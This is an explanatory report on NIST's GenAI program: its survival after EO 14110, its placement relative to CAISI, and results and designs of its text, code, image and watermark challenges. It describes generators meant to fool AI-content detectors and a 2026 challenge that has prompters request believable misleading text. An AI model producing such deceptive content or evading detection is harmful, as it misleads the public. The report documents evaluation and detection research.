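# NIST GenAI after the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the creation of CAISI

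## What is NIST GenAI, and why did it not end with Executive Order 14110?

NIST GenAI is a US government program that tests AI systems that generate text, code, images or audio, and systems that try to detect AI-made content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in April 2024, while Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, was in force. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but the program continued. NIST accepted the last entries to its first challenge a week later and published the results in June 2025. In October 2026, NIST's website for the program listed two ongoing challenges and two upcoming ones.

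NIST counted GenAI toward the tasks Biden set in EO 14110, but the order neither named nor funded the program. Revoking the order removed one reason for running GenAI but did not end the program. Trump's officials could still have closed it, and a second order in January 2025 gave them an occasion to do so.

NIST is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. It develops test methods, reference data and voluntary standards. For decades it has also run public evaluations in which outside teams try their systems on data from NIST, and NIST scores the output. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) runs GenAI the same way. The first challenge used newswire articles from the Document Understanding Conferences, summarization contests that NIST held in the 2000s.

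### The contest between generators and discriminators

NIST (2024) called GenAI a "cat-and-mouse" test in a Q&A for participants. Systems called generators produce content meant to pass as human work, and discriminators, also called detectors, score how likely it is that an item came from an AI. Teams could enter generators, discriminators or both.

The first challenge, a pilot described in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), covered only written summaries. Each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to write a summary of at most 250 words, without human help, for an imagined intelligence-style reader, a "supervisory information analyst." NIST mixed these with summaries by human writers. The discriminators saw the summaries without the source articles and scored each from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those they judged more likely to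 be AI-written.

Generators had two rounds and discriminators had three. In the first discriminator round, the AI summaries came from NIST's baseline systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The second round added summaries from the outside generator teams, and the third added their next batch. Generator and discriminator teams could see their scores between rounds and adjust their systems.

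Every summary in the pilot was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, so the results do not cover text that a person drafts and a chatbot polishes. NIST also did not judge whether the summaries were true.

### AUC and the Brier score

NIST's main measure for discriminators is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a discriminator gives a higher score to a randomly chosen AI-made item than to a randomly chosen human-made one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

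Suppose a discriminator gives three AI-written summaries scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two human-written ones 0.5 and 0.1. There are six possible pairs of one AI summary and one human summary, and the AI summary scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A discriminator that gives every summary a score of 0.5 ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half a win, so its AUC is 0.5.

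The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the Brier score depends on their size. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for an AI-made item and 0 for a human-made one. If a discriminator gives an AI-written text 0.9, the gap is 0.1 and the Brier score for that text is 0.01. If it gives a human-written text 0.9, the Brier score is 0.81, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A discriminator that always gives 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on every text.

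AUC and the Brier score can disagree sharply. A discriminator that gives every AI text 0.02 and every human text 0.01 has a perfect AUC of 1. But its Brier score on the AI texts is about 0.96, close to the worst possible, because 0.02 read as a probability means that a text is almost certainly human.

For this reason Iyer and colleagues also split the Brier score in two. BrierT is the average over AI-made items ("targets") and BrierN the average over human-made ones ("non-targets"). The overall score is then

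Brier = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN

where λ is the share of AI-made items that one expects to meet in the world. Since nobody usually knows that share, the custom is to set λ at one half. The weighting matters because the pilot's test sets were lopsided. The second-round set held 430 AI summaries and only 100 human ones. A discriminator that called everything AI would be wrong on 100 items out of 530, for a plain average of about 0.19, which looks better than always answering 0.5. With equal weights it gets 0.5, which is much worse.

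The goal for generators is the reverse. When discriminators score an AUC of about 0.5 on a generator's summaries, they cannot tell the summaries from human writing. Below 0.5, the discriminators tend to rate the AI text as more human than the human text. Iyer and colleagues treat this second case as a matter of national security and public safety, because an adversary could use such a generator to deceive.

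### What EO 14110 asked for, and what the revocation changed

NIST's page on carrying out EO 14110 listed the GenAI announcement of 29 April 2024 under three tasks from section 4.1(a) of the order. One was to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. The others concerned testing environments and guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The same entry also listed ARIA, a May 2024 program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI in realistic use.

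In the press, THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* also presented GenAI as part of NIST's answer to the order's call for standards and best practices for detecting AI-generated content. NIST did not make that link in its own entry, though GenAI's subject plainly fits. The order covered synthetic content in a separate section, 4.5, to which NIST responded with a separate report. NIST chose to run GenAI as a contest between generators and discriminators, which neither section required.

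Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day in office through EO 14148, as he later reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). But the law firm Wiley observed in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025) that "big questions" remained about the many things agencies had already done, or were still doing, to carry out Biden's order.

In a new order on 23 January 2025, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told three White House advisers to "immediately review" all actions that agencies had taken under EO 14110. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions that the review identified, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law," as quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). The test was fairly narrow. According to the White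 House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), agencies were to change what was "inconsistent with enhancing America's leadership in AI." The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) described this as a 180-day review, but the order sets 180 days as the deadline for a new AI action plan.

GenAI fell within the review's scope because NIST had listed the program as a step in carrying out EO 14110. NIST does not appear to have said publicly whether reviewers examined GenAI and approved it or never examined it. It mentions no review on the GenAI program page or in its later slides about the program.

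An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It cannot appropriate money or give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. Revoking an order ends the instruction and its deadlines, so after 20 January 2025 section 4.1 no longer required NIST to produce benchmarks. But an agency may continue work that its own statutes allow until its leaders stop the work or the money runs out. Congress has given NIST a standing mandate for measurement research, and explicitly extended it to AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That mandate easily covers a public test of text generators.

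A case number also weakly suggests that the laboratory was preparing GenAI early. Before the pilot could start, NIST's Research Protection Office had to decide whether it counted as research on human subjects, and Iyer and colleagues give the case number as ITL-2023-0644. If "2023" is the year of filing, ITL had filed paperwork for a "Generative AI Challenge" by the end of that year. EO 14110 was issued on 30 October 2023, so the case number does not show which came first.

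Work on the program continued through the first months of 2025 without a visible break. The pilot's last round closed on 27 January, four days after Trump ordered the review. In March, Awad, Iyer and colleagues (2025) published the next stage's rules for one side of the contest, *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, and the program held its first text workshop. NIST's editorial board approved the pilot report on 10 June. These dates make it unlikely that the program was ordered to stop, even temporarily.

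### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

NIST's US AI Safety Institute did change. The Biden administration had announced it two days after EO 14110, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

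CAISI's job is to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American AI systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and represents the United States abroad in opposing what Commerce calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

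How much of this was new is debatable. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same" and noted that several other AI activities had carried over from the Biden years. Commerce said the center would stay within NIST and work regularly with ITL.

According to NIST's records, GenAI, a program for testing AI that launched under Biden, belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), not to the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. The title page of the June 2025 pilot report lists the Information Access Division, a part of ITL, as supporting all the work. In slides for its outside advisory committee that same month, NIST (2025) said that CAISI would collaborate with "AI programs in the Information Technology Laboratory," which implies that those programs are outside CAISI.

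The clearest evidence is a later presentation to the committee, on 27 March 2026, in which NIST (2026) divided its AI work into CAISI, ITL, and an "Enterprise AI" effort for the agency's own use of the technology. GenAI appears under ITL, next to ARIA.

The two bodies also test in different ways. CAISI's agreements with leading AI companies give it privileged access to models before and after release, permission to try to break their safeguards, and a confidential channel for the results. GenAI runs open competitions. Organizations register, sign a data agreement and submit their systems' output, and anonymized scores appear on a public leaderboard. CAISI has since become more closed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

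GenAI stayed within ITL, but its division changed, at least on paper. The March 2026 slides still list Mark Przybocki as chief of the Information Access Division. But the program page, NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025), last updated on 7 May 2026, names the Technology Test and Evaluation Division as the administrator. NIST does not seem to have explained whether it renamed the old division or moved the program in a reorganization.

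### A new policy reason for the same program

GenAI had no obvious place in White House policy for six months after the revocation, until the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, and by NIST's count over 25 of them name the agency. One of those is to "support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models," which NIST quoted beneath its description of GenAI in the March 2026 slides.

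NIST listed GenAI and ARIA together under EO 14110 in 2024 and again under Trump's plan in 2026. NIST made the connection to the plan itself, and it is loose, because the line in the plan does not mention GenAI and the same slides also attach it to several CAISI projects. Still, GenAI's managers can cite it when they have to justify the work.

GenAI's stated emphasis also shifted. In 2024 NIST hoped that GenAI would "promote information integrity," and one of the pilot's goals was to develop technology for tracing fake or misleading information. The Action Plan calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. In the 2026 slides NIST describes GenAI only as support for "research and measurement science" across text, images, video, code and deepfakes. Staff may have chosen that language to suit the new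 policy, but this is a guess, since a slide has little room for detail and the pilot report of June 2025 still mentioned safeguarding information integrity.

The Action Plan still supports detecting fakes. It suggests turning another NIST deepfake evaluation, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a benchmark for forensic tools.

Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence," leaving legal definitions unchanged for now. GenAI's website now calls it a "super intelligence testing and evaluation program." CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). For GenAI, only the vocabulary seems to have changed, because the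 site still describes generators, discriminators and an adversarial test between them.

NIST's authority to run GenAI with or without EO 14110 explains the program's survival better than its place in ITL, outside the institute with "safety" in its name. There is little evidence that this placement saved it. Lutnick renamed the institute and kept most of its duties, so GenAI might well have survived there too, perhaps with more attention to national security and foreign models. Being in ITL probably did give the program continuity. Iyer, Seo, Awad and Lee all worked on both the text pilot and the image plan that followed it, and they did not have to fit their work to CAISI's new mission. Being in ITL also left GenAI dependent on the laboratory's own money and staff.

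## Which challenges were finished after January 2025, and what did they find?

NIST finished two challenges after January 2025, a text pilot and a code pilot, but appears to have published findings only for the text pilot. That pilot tested how well discriminators could tell AI-written summaries from human ones. By the last round, the best discriminators could detect summaries from most generators, but most discriminators still missed those from a few generators. The code pilot ran for two rounds and tested how well AI systems write tests for small programs. An image challenge from the 2024 launch has rules but no public results.

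### Who took part in the text pilot

In *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, their slides for the March 2025 workshop, Lee and Iyer (2025) counted 172 registrants from 83 organizations, but only six teams submitted generators and 11 submitted discriminators, with four teams doing both. Six of the discriminator teams came from companies, four from universities and one from government. NIST identifies the teams only by codes such as 804fe, so outsiders cannot tell which products or research groups did well. Lee and Iyer wanted more developers of frontier models to take part.

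NIST used 45 topics, each with four human-written summaries. It started with ten topics and added more each round, keeping the earlier human summaries in the test set. A team could enter many times, and each entry contained a score for every summary in that round.

| Discriminator round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside teams | Entries | Discriminator win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
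| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161 (one from NIST) | 76% |

Lee and Iyer calculated the win rates by pairing discriminator entries with generator entries. They counted a win for the discriminator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT (the Brier score on AI-made items) was below 0.25.

That rule is generous to discriminators because it ignores false alarms. A discriminator that gives every AI summary 0.99 and every human summary 0.98 wins, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would label every human summary as AI-written. This is a practical problem, since some first-round entries did give human summaries scores close to 1.

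### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

In the first round, the discriminators' AUCs against NIST's two baselines ranged from about 0.34, well below chance, to a perfect 1. Entry 12 from one academic team, 6655b, had an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4. The same team's entry 15 gave every summary a score at or near zero, so its BrierT against GPT-3.5 was 1.0000, the worst possible.

The pilot found no significant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in how well their text passed for human. Iyer and colleagues compared the two models' results across all 50 entries with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.11 for AUC and 0.07 for BrierT, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

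If anything, the good discriminators detected GPT-4's summaries more easily than GPT-3.5's. Iyer and colleagues list 12 entries with an AUC above 0.9 and low Brier scores against GPT-3.5, and all 12 had a higher AUC against GPT-4. This is limited evidence, because nine of the 12 entries came from one academic team, 804fe. NIST also had only 24 summaries from GPT-3.5, compared with 40 from GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 could not take in enough text to summarize four of the ten topics.

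### Which systems did best in the last round

The most convincing discriminator came from b3cd9, a company that submitted only one entry per round. Iyer and colleagues' strict standard for the third round required an AUC of at least 0.995 and Brier scores below 0.0125 on both AI and human summaries. The company's entry met that standard against 26 of the roughly 50 generator entries, including GPT-4 and at least one entry from each of five of the six outside generator teams.

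This company's results are also the best evidence that discriminators really improved. Against GPT-4, its AUC rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third. Its BrierT fell from 0.049 to 0.0001, and its BrierN, the score on human summaries, fell from 0.074 to 0.006. The test sets differed, but the company submitted one entry per round, so it had little chance to tune its system by trial and error.

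Another company, 18126, shows how badly a strong discriminator can fail on unfamiliar text. Its entry 397 had an AUC of 0.9972 against seven generator entries and 0.4972 against four others. Those odd figures make it possible to work out what the discriminator did:

- Its BrierN was 0.0056, or 1/180. That fits a system that gave one of the 180 human summaries a score of 1 and the rest 0.
- Against the seven entries it caught, its BrierT was 0, so it gave every AI summary a 1. Each AI summary then beats 179 human ones and ties with one, and (179 + ½)/180 is 0.9972.
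- Against the four it missed, its BrierT was 1, so it gave every AI summary a 0. Each then ties with 179 human summaries and loses to one, and (179 × ½)/180 is 0.4972.

The discriminator labeled each batch either entirely AI or entirely human. All seven batches it caught came from one company, 87a8c, but so did two of the batches it missed. Iyer and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The discriminator may have relied on some quirk of style or formatting that only certain generators had.

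Iyer and colleagues single out generator entries 53 and 95 from 804fe, the academic team behind most of the good first-round discriminators, and entry 110 from 87a8c. The most lopsided result was entry 95 against one of 18126's discriminators, with an AUC of 0.0083. The discriminator rated the AI summary as more likely to be AI than the human one in fewer than one pair in a hundred, so it separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly but labeled them the wrong way round.

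Iyer and colleagues conclude that some generators could deceive most discriminators, but they show this in color-coded grids without giving counts, so it is harder to say how many discriminators each generator fooled. Their list of the 27 worst failures involves only ten of the 161 discriminator entries, which makes it better evidence of how completely a discriminator can fail than of how often that happens.

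### Did detection really improve?

The win rate rose from 52% to 76%, and Iyer and colleagues also found more AUCs close to 1 in each successive round. They take this as a sign that discriminators generally improved, but note that the test sets changed. They seem right that discriminators improved, but the size of the improvement is doubtful because factors other than better technology may explain part of the rise.

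Five of the 11 discriminator teams had dropped out by the third round, and if the weaker ones left, the average would have risen even if nobody improved. The figures also count entries instead of teams. Company 18126 alone submitted 92 of the 161 entries in the third round, so the 76% largely reflects the performance of one company's system.

Feedback may also have helped. Teams saw a score for every entry, so each of the 92 entries was a chance to learn what worked on that test set. In addition, 100 of the 180 human summaries in the third round had appeared in the second. The teams did not have the answers, but a system that works well on those summaries might do worse on new ones.

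Lee and Iyer also found entries that were not "real" submissions, including one that gave every summary a score of 1. They said NIST would have to remove such entries before drawing inferences. The June report still counts 348 valid discriminator entries, the same number as in March, so NIST probably left them in.

Some discriminators did work very well on this test, but these caveats make the trend a poor guide to whether detection is improving faster than generation. Iyer and colleagues write in their abstract that AI summaries "increasingly resemble human writing," yet discriminators caught them more often as the pilot went on.

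### How far the text results apply

These results are for 2024 systems. The baselines are now several generations old, and the outside teams' generators date from before the last round closed in January 2025. Iyer and colleagues note that detectors often depend on the particular generators they were built for and may perform poorly on unknown ones. Entry 397 had this problem within a single contest. A near-perfect AUC in the pilot is therefore weak evidence that the same discriminator would catch text from a model released in 2026.

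Results from news summaries may not apply to student essays, fiction, legal writing or conversation. Iyer and colleagues also worry that some discriminators may have picked up on linguistic habits specific to the human summaries. For schools and offices, the largest gap may be the lack of text written by people and AI together, which Iyer and colleagues recommend studying next.

Even the best result, one false alarm in 180 human summaries (about 0.6%), would need care outside a contest. If that rate held for student essays, which the pilot gives no reason to assume, a university checking 10,000 essays students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 56.

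Lee and Iyer present their figures as descriptive statistics and warn that the results do not necessarily carry over to real applications. They describe the pilot as preparation for a larger study that could realistically measure the gap between generators and discriminators.

### The code pilot

The code pilot is the first GenAI challenge that NIST is known to have both opened and closed after Trump revoked EO 14110. NIST wanted to know how well AI can write tests for elementary software. It published its *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2025) on 16 July 2025 and accepted first-round entries from 23 July to 12 September. The pilot had no discriminators, and entries did not have to pass as human work.

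A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with chosen inputs and checks the result. In the pilot, an AI system had to write unit tests for a Python function from a written specification, without seeing the function itself. The tests had to run in pytest, a common testing package.

The first round had 50 specifications. Forty described a single function (the plan says "method") of at most 15 lines, and ten described one or two functions of up to 30 lines each. For every specification NIST held back three programs:

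- a correct one
- one with a deliberate error in its logic
- one without many of the checks that reject invalid input, such as text where the function expects a number

Good tests pass on the correct program and fail on both of the others.

Each team had to run its system with a fixed prompt and with at least one custom prompt. NIST wrote the fixed prompt, which was the same for every team. It asked for a comprehensive set of tests, including edge cases and invalid inputs, but only tests the model was confident were correct. Teams wrote their own custom prompts and could submit up to nine. They could give the model their own attempt at the function but no tests written by people. Comparing results from the two kinds of prompt would help separate the quality of a model from the skill of the person prompting it.

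NIST planned five scores for each system and prompt:

1. the share of problems with correct tests, meaning tests that pass on the correct program
2. the share with correct tests that also catch the logic error
3. the share that catch the missing input checks as well
4. the share that do all this and reach 100% line coverage, which means that every line of the correct program runs during the tests
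5. the average line coverage of correct tests

The first four are cumulative, so a system can only lose ground from one to the next.

### NIST's "add" example

NIST illustrates the scoring with a function called `add`, which should return the sum of two integers and raise a `TypeError`, Python's standard error for data of the wrong type, if either input is not an integer. The sample answer checks that `add(2, 3)` returns 5 and that `add("abc", 5)` raises a `TypeError`.

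Both checks pass on the correct program, so the tests count as correct. The program with the logic error returns x + 2y instead of x + y, so `add(2, 3)` gives 8. The first check then fails, which means the tests detect the error.

The third program returns x + y without checking its inputs, and the tests don't catch this. Python cannot add text to a number, so `add("abc", 5)` raises a `TypeError` anyway and the check passes. A test with two pieces of text would have exposed the flaw, because `add("abc", "def")` joins them into "abcdef" without raising an error. The sample answer therefore counts toward the first two scores but not the next two.

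NIST's *GenAI* code page for the pilot has a nearly identical sample that does use `"abc"` and `"def"`, so that version would catch both errors. The plan also gives the original sample's line coverage as 33%, which looks like a mistake because the two checks together seem to run the whole function. One reaches the line that returns the sum, and the other reaches the line that raises the error.

The specification for the same function can mislead even a careful tester. Python treats `True` as a kind of integer, equal to 1, so a model could reasonably write a test that requires `add(True, 2)` to return 3. But NIST's correct program rejects `True` and raises an error. The correct program would therefore fail that test, and the model would fail the whole problem, however good its other tests were. A model that tests more edge cases is more likely to make such an error.

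For the second round, which ran from 5 December 2025 to 6 March 2026, NIST rewrote specifications to remove ambiguity about the correct output for edge cases. It also let teams submit ten times a day instead of once. Because the specifications changed, any rise in scores between the rounds could reflect clearer instructions as much as better models.

### No published findings on code

NIST scheduled preliminary results for 26 September 2025 and 13 March 2026 and set up an online scoreboard for them. But it does not seem to have published a report giving the scores or the number of teams. In October 2026 the only publications of results on NIST's main GenAI page were the report and slides from the text pilot.

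There is also no record of a code workshop. NIST said in its 2024 Q&A that it would hold a workshop after each evaluation cycle, and it did so for text. In April 2026, a month after the second code round closed, the date of the code workshop was still "TBD."

So the code pilot was completed, but the public has learned almost nothing about AI from it. Even if published, the scores would have had limits. NIST adapted some of the problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections from 2021 that many models have probably seen in training. The functions were also at most 30 lines long, much smaller than the programs that software companies have to test. The comparison between fixed and custom prompts would still have been worth publishing.

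### What happened to the text-to-image pilot

When GenAI launched, Maginative's *NIST Launches GenAI Program to Evaluate and Measure Generative AI Technologies* described the pilot as covering both text and text-to-image systems. By June 2024, NIST had limited the first stage to text and postponed images to a later cycle.

NIST resumed the image pilot on 13 March 2025, when it released rules for generators and discriminators. Under NIST's *GenAI Image Generators Specification* (2025), a generator would receive short scene descriptions and produce up to ten realistic images for each. One image had to use NIST's description unchanged. The system could rework the prompt for the others, but only automatically. NIST would strip the files' metadata so that discriminators could not use it to identify an image's source.

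NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) has discriminators score these images alongside photographs and frames from films or videos. The metrics are much the same as in the text pilot, and so is a major limitation. The contest would cover only images made entirely by AI and exclude altered photographs, which include many deepfakes.

NIST promised a leaderboard and a final report with anonymized team names. Neither the report nor any scores seem to be public, and it is unclear whether any round took place. NIST may have run the contest without writing it up, attracted too few teams, or dropped the plan. By October 2026, NIST was advertising a new image challenge as "Coming Soon."

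## What is the program running in 2026, and what has been delayed?

In October 2026, NIST listed two GenAI challenges as ongoing, one on text and one on image watermarks, but neither seems to have started testing systems. The text challenge is well behind NIST's first schedule, under which it would have ended in June 2026. NIST had not yet published rules for the watermark challenge. It had also announced image and audio challenges without giving dates.

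### How the 2026 text challenge works

The text pilot asked whether AI text could pass for human writing. The 2026 challenge repeats that question and adds another, which is whether the public would believe the text. NIST (2025) published the first rules in *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, and NIST (2026) revised them in *2026 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*. The contest works like this:

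1. Generator teams send NIST their AI systems as Docker images, which are software packages containing everything a program needs to run.
2. Prompter teams receive a list of topic statements. For each one they write a prompt that asks for an accurate text and another that asks for a misleading text the public would find believable.
3. NIST runs the prompts through the generators on its own servers.
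4. NIST runs the discriminators, also submitted as Docker images, on AI-written and human-written texts. For each text, a discriminator estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote it and what share of the public would believe its main message.

Prompters don't write the texts themselves, so NIST judges them by how the resulting texts fare with the discriminators. Every generator team must also register with a prompter and submit its own prompts.

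In the pilot, teams ran their own systems and could learn from the score on each entry. In 2026, teams will not see the test set, and NIST will limit the number of submissions. These rules should make it harder to tune a system to the test by trial and error. This time NIST also plans to name the teams in its report, so outsiders could see whose systems did well.

By default the systems run without internet access. NIST makes an exception for generators that call approved commercial models, and gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. A team using one of these models must add something of its own, such as further training or a system for looking up information, because NIST will run unmodified models itself as baselines.

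In February 2026 NIST also restricted the contest to American models, citing "security and compliance reasons." The rule excludes DeepSeek and other Chinese models, as well as anything built on them. The results will therefore provide little evidence of how well discriminators detect text from foreign models.

### What counts as success

Under the February plan, a generator succeeds when discriminators have an AUC close to 0.5 and a Brier score close to 0.25 on its text. The 2025 plan set targets of an AUC of 0.5 or less and a Brier score of 0.25 or more, so a generator could also succeed by making AI text seem more human than human writing. NIST now calls that result "an artifact of over-deception."

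The new target makes more sense. Under the 2025 rule, the pilot's most lopsided result, generator entry 95's AUC of 0.0083 against one discriminator, would have counted as a great success, even though the text was clearly distinguishable from human writing.

The Brier score and AUC need to be read together. Suppose a discriminator labels three quarters of the AI texts and three quarters of the human texts correctly and the rest incorrectly, all with complete confidence. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had answered 0.5 for every text, but its AUC of 0.75 shows that it is not guessing.

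Prompters have the same two targets as generators. Discriminators aim for the opposite, an AUC near 1 and a Brier score near 0. These targets may not be final. In June 2026 NIST still listed the older generator targets on the challenge's web page, and it said it would adjust the plan after talking to participants.

### How NIST plans to measure belief

The believability score runs from 0 to 1 and predicts the share of the public that would believe a text's main message, whether or not it is true. A score of 0.8 predicts that 80% would believe it. Discriminators receive no source document to check the text against, but teams may add their own fact-checking tools.

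High believability scores count in favor of generators and prompters. But the scores are predictions by other teams' software, so NIST plans to check them against ratings from human readers. In the 2025 plan, NIST asks each reader for a number between 0 and 1, where below 0.2 means "I strongly disbelieve it," 0.4 to 0.6 means "unsure," and above 0.8 means "I strongly believe it." NIST has not specified how many readers it will ask or how it will choose them.

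NIST also has to decide how to turn those numbers into a share of the public. An average of 0.65 across 100 readers could mean that all of them answered 0.65 and lean toward believing the text, or that 65 answered 1 and 35 answered 0, rejecting it completely. The average therefore doesn't show what share of people believe the text. NIST could count everyone above some cutoff, but neither plan gives one.

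The February revision introduced a more serious problem. NIST still defines a discriminator's score as a prediction of what the public would believe, but it now counts low scores for misleading texts as a success. If 80% of readers would believe a false story, the correct prediction is 0.8, but a discriminator would do better on this measure by answering 0.2. The 2025 plan avoided this problem because discriminators did well when their scores matched the share of people who strongly believed the text.

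It is also unclear how NIST will know which texts are misleading. Each text is labeled according to what the prompter asked for, and NIST mentions no step for checking the facts. Some labels could be wrong, because an AI system can make mistakes when asked for an accurate text, and may refuse to write a misleading one or write something harmless instead.

NIST says it is collecting misleading text to train detectors to recognize it. This reason appears in a footnote to the 2025 plan and on NIST's web page for the challenge, but not in the February plan. Teams will get a development set with human ratings of believability, but NIST reserves the right to keep the full test set private, so other researchers may get little of the data.

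### How far the text challenge has slipped

NIST has rescheduled the challenge at least twice. The table compares the dates in NIST's 2025 plan, its February 2026 plan and its web page as of June 2026. The dry run is a rehearsal on sample data.

| Stage | 2025 plan | February 2026 plan | June 2026 web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 15 October to 31 December 2025 | 9 to 31 March 2026 | 9 March to 30 April 2026 |
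| Round-table with participants | 21 January 2026 | 27 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dry run | 28 January to 25 March 2026 | 25 May to 30 June 2026 | September to October 2026 |
| Main evaluation | 22 April to 17 June 2026 | 27 July to 31 August and 28 September to 30 October 2026 | No dates |

On 25 October 2026, NIST's program page gave October as the launch month but said dry-run submissions "will be available soon." By then the dry run was about nine months behind the first plan and five months behind the second. Under the February plan, the whole challenge would have ended on 30 October. NIST does not seem to have announced the opening of the dry run since then.

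NIST has given no reason for any of these changes. Registration was originally due to open on 15 October 2025, during the government shutdown, which might explain the first delay but not the later ones. The design also became more complicated. NIST rewrote the technical requirements for submitted systems between the two plans, and running other people's software securely is more work than scoring files they upload. The added complexity may have contributed to the delays, but this is a guess.

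### Watermarking, images and audio

A watermark in an AI-made image is a hidden signal that software can find later. The GenAI watermark challenge will test both embedding and detecting this signal. In the other challenges, discriminators work with content that nobody has marked. Watermarks can work well when a company adds them to everything its generator makes, but they don't help detect images from generators that leave them out.

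In October 2026, NIST listed the watermark challenge as ongoing, with a launch that month, but also said its evaluation plan would be available "soon." The challenge is therefore better described as announced than as running. Without the plan, it is unclear whether NIST will test if watermarks survive cropping, compression or deliberate attempts to remove them. Such tests would matter a great deal in practice.

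The audio challenge is also only an announcement. It will cover generators and discriminators, but NIST has published no rules.

In May 2024, THE Journal reported that NIST's challenge for text-to-image systems was "set to start soon." The image pilot that NIST planned in 2025 has probably lapsed, although NIST has not said it was canceled. The upcoming "2026 GenAI Image" challenge could reuse the old rules or replace them.

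In June 2026, GenAI's website listed another image project, a benchmark for deepfake detectors. NIST plans to start with realistic AI-generated faces that belong to no real person, then swap faces or bodies, or change the context. It will also alter some images to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to human eyes. The benchmark would cover altered images, which the 2025 image pilot excluded. NIST gives no schedule.

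### How the program's aims have changed

NIST's central question is much the same as in 2024. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches Evaluation Program for GenAI Technologies* (2024) described the pilot as a study of how human and synthetic content differ and how the findings could help people tell them apart. At launch, NIST also asked which models could deceive both "the best discriminators" and humans, as quoted in THE Journal.

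The 2026 text challenge adds two topics, the effect of prompts and why people believe false AI text. It also includes human readers, whereas the pilot's published results cover only software discriminators. But NIST plans to ask these readers whether they believe a text, not whether they think an AI wrote it, so part of the 2024 question, whether people can recognize AI text, will remain open. NIST now lists "driving AI innovation" as the first benefit of taking part, ahead of a responsible AI ecosystem and better standards.

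The focus on misleading text may seem surprising because the AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

The instruction does not directly conflict with the misleading-text task, because it covers only one voluntary guide, not NIST's research. NIST published the first text plan about two months after the Action Plan and kept the task when it revised the rules in February. Its staff evidently did not think the instruction ruled the task out. They may still have chosen their words carefully, since both plans refer to "misleading" or "non-credible" information instead of misinformation.

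### AITE and tests on private data

The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which runs GenAI, launched a second program in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). AITE tests models on data that NIST keeps private, which makes it much less likely that a model can score well by remembering questions and answers from its training. The GenAI code pilot carried this risk because NIST adapted some of its tasks from public collections.

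*NIST AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026) describes two ways for outsiders to take part. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same tasks. NIST intends to publish a leaderboard that names the models and gives the uncertainty in each score.

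AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the first tasks involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period was to begin in August 2026. The road map has four phases:

1. add a very limited number of tests and models, and practice working with outside partners
2. add a small number, with more kinds of task and new ways of measuring performance
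3. add a large number
4. keep growing and adapt to new needs

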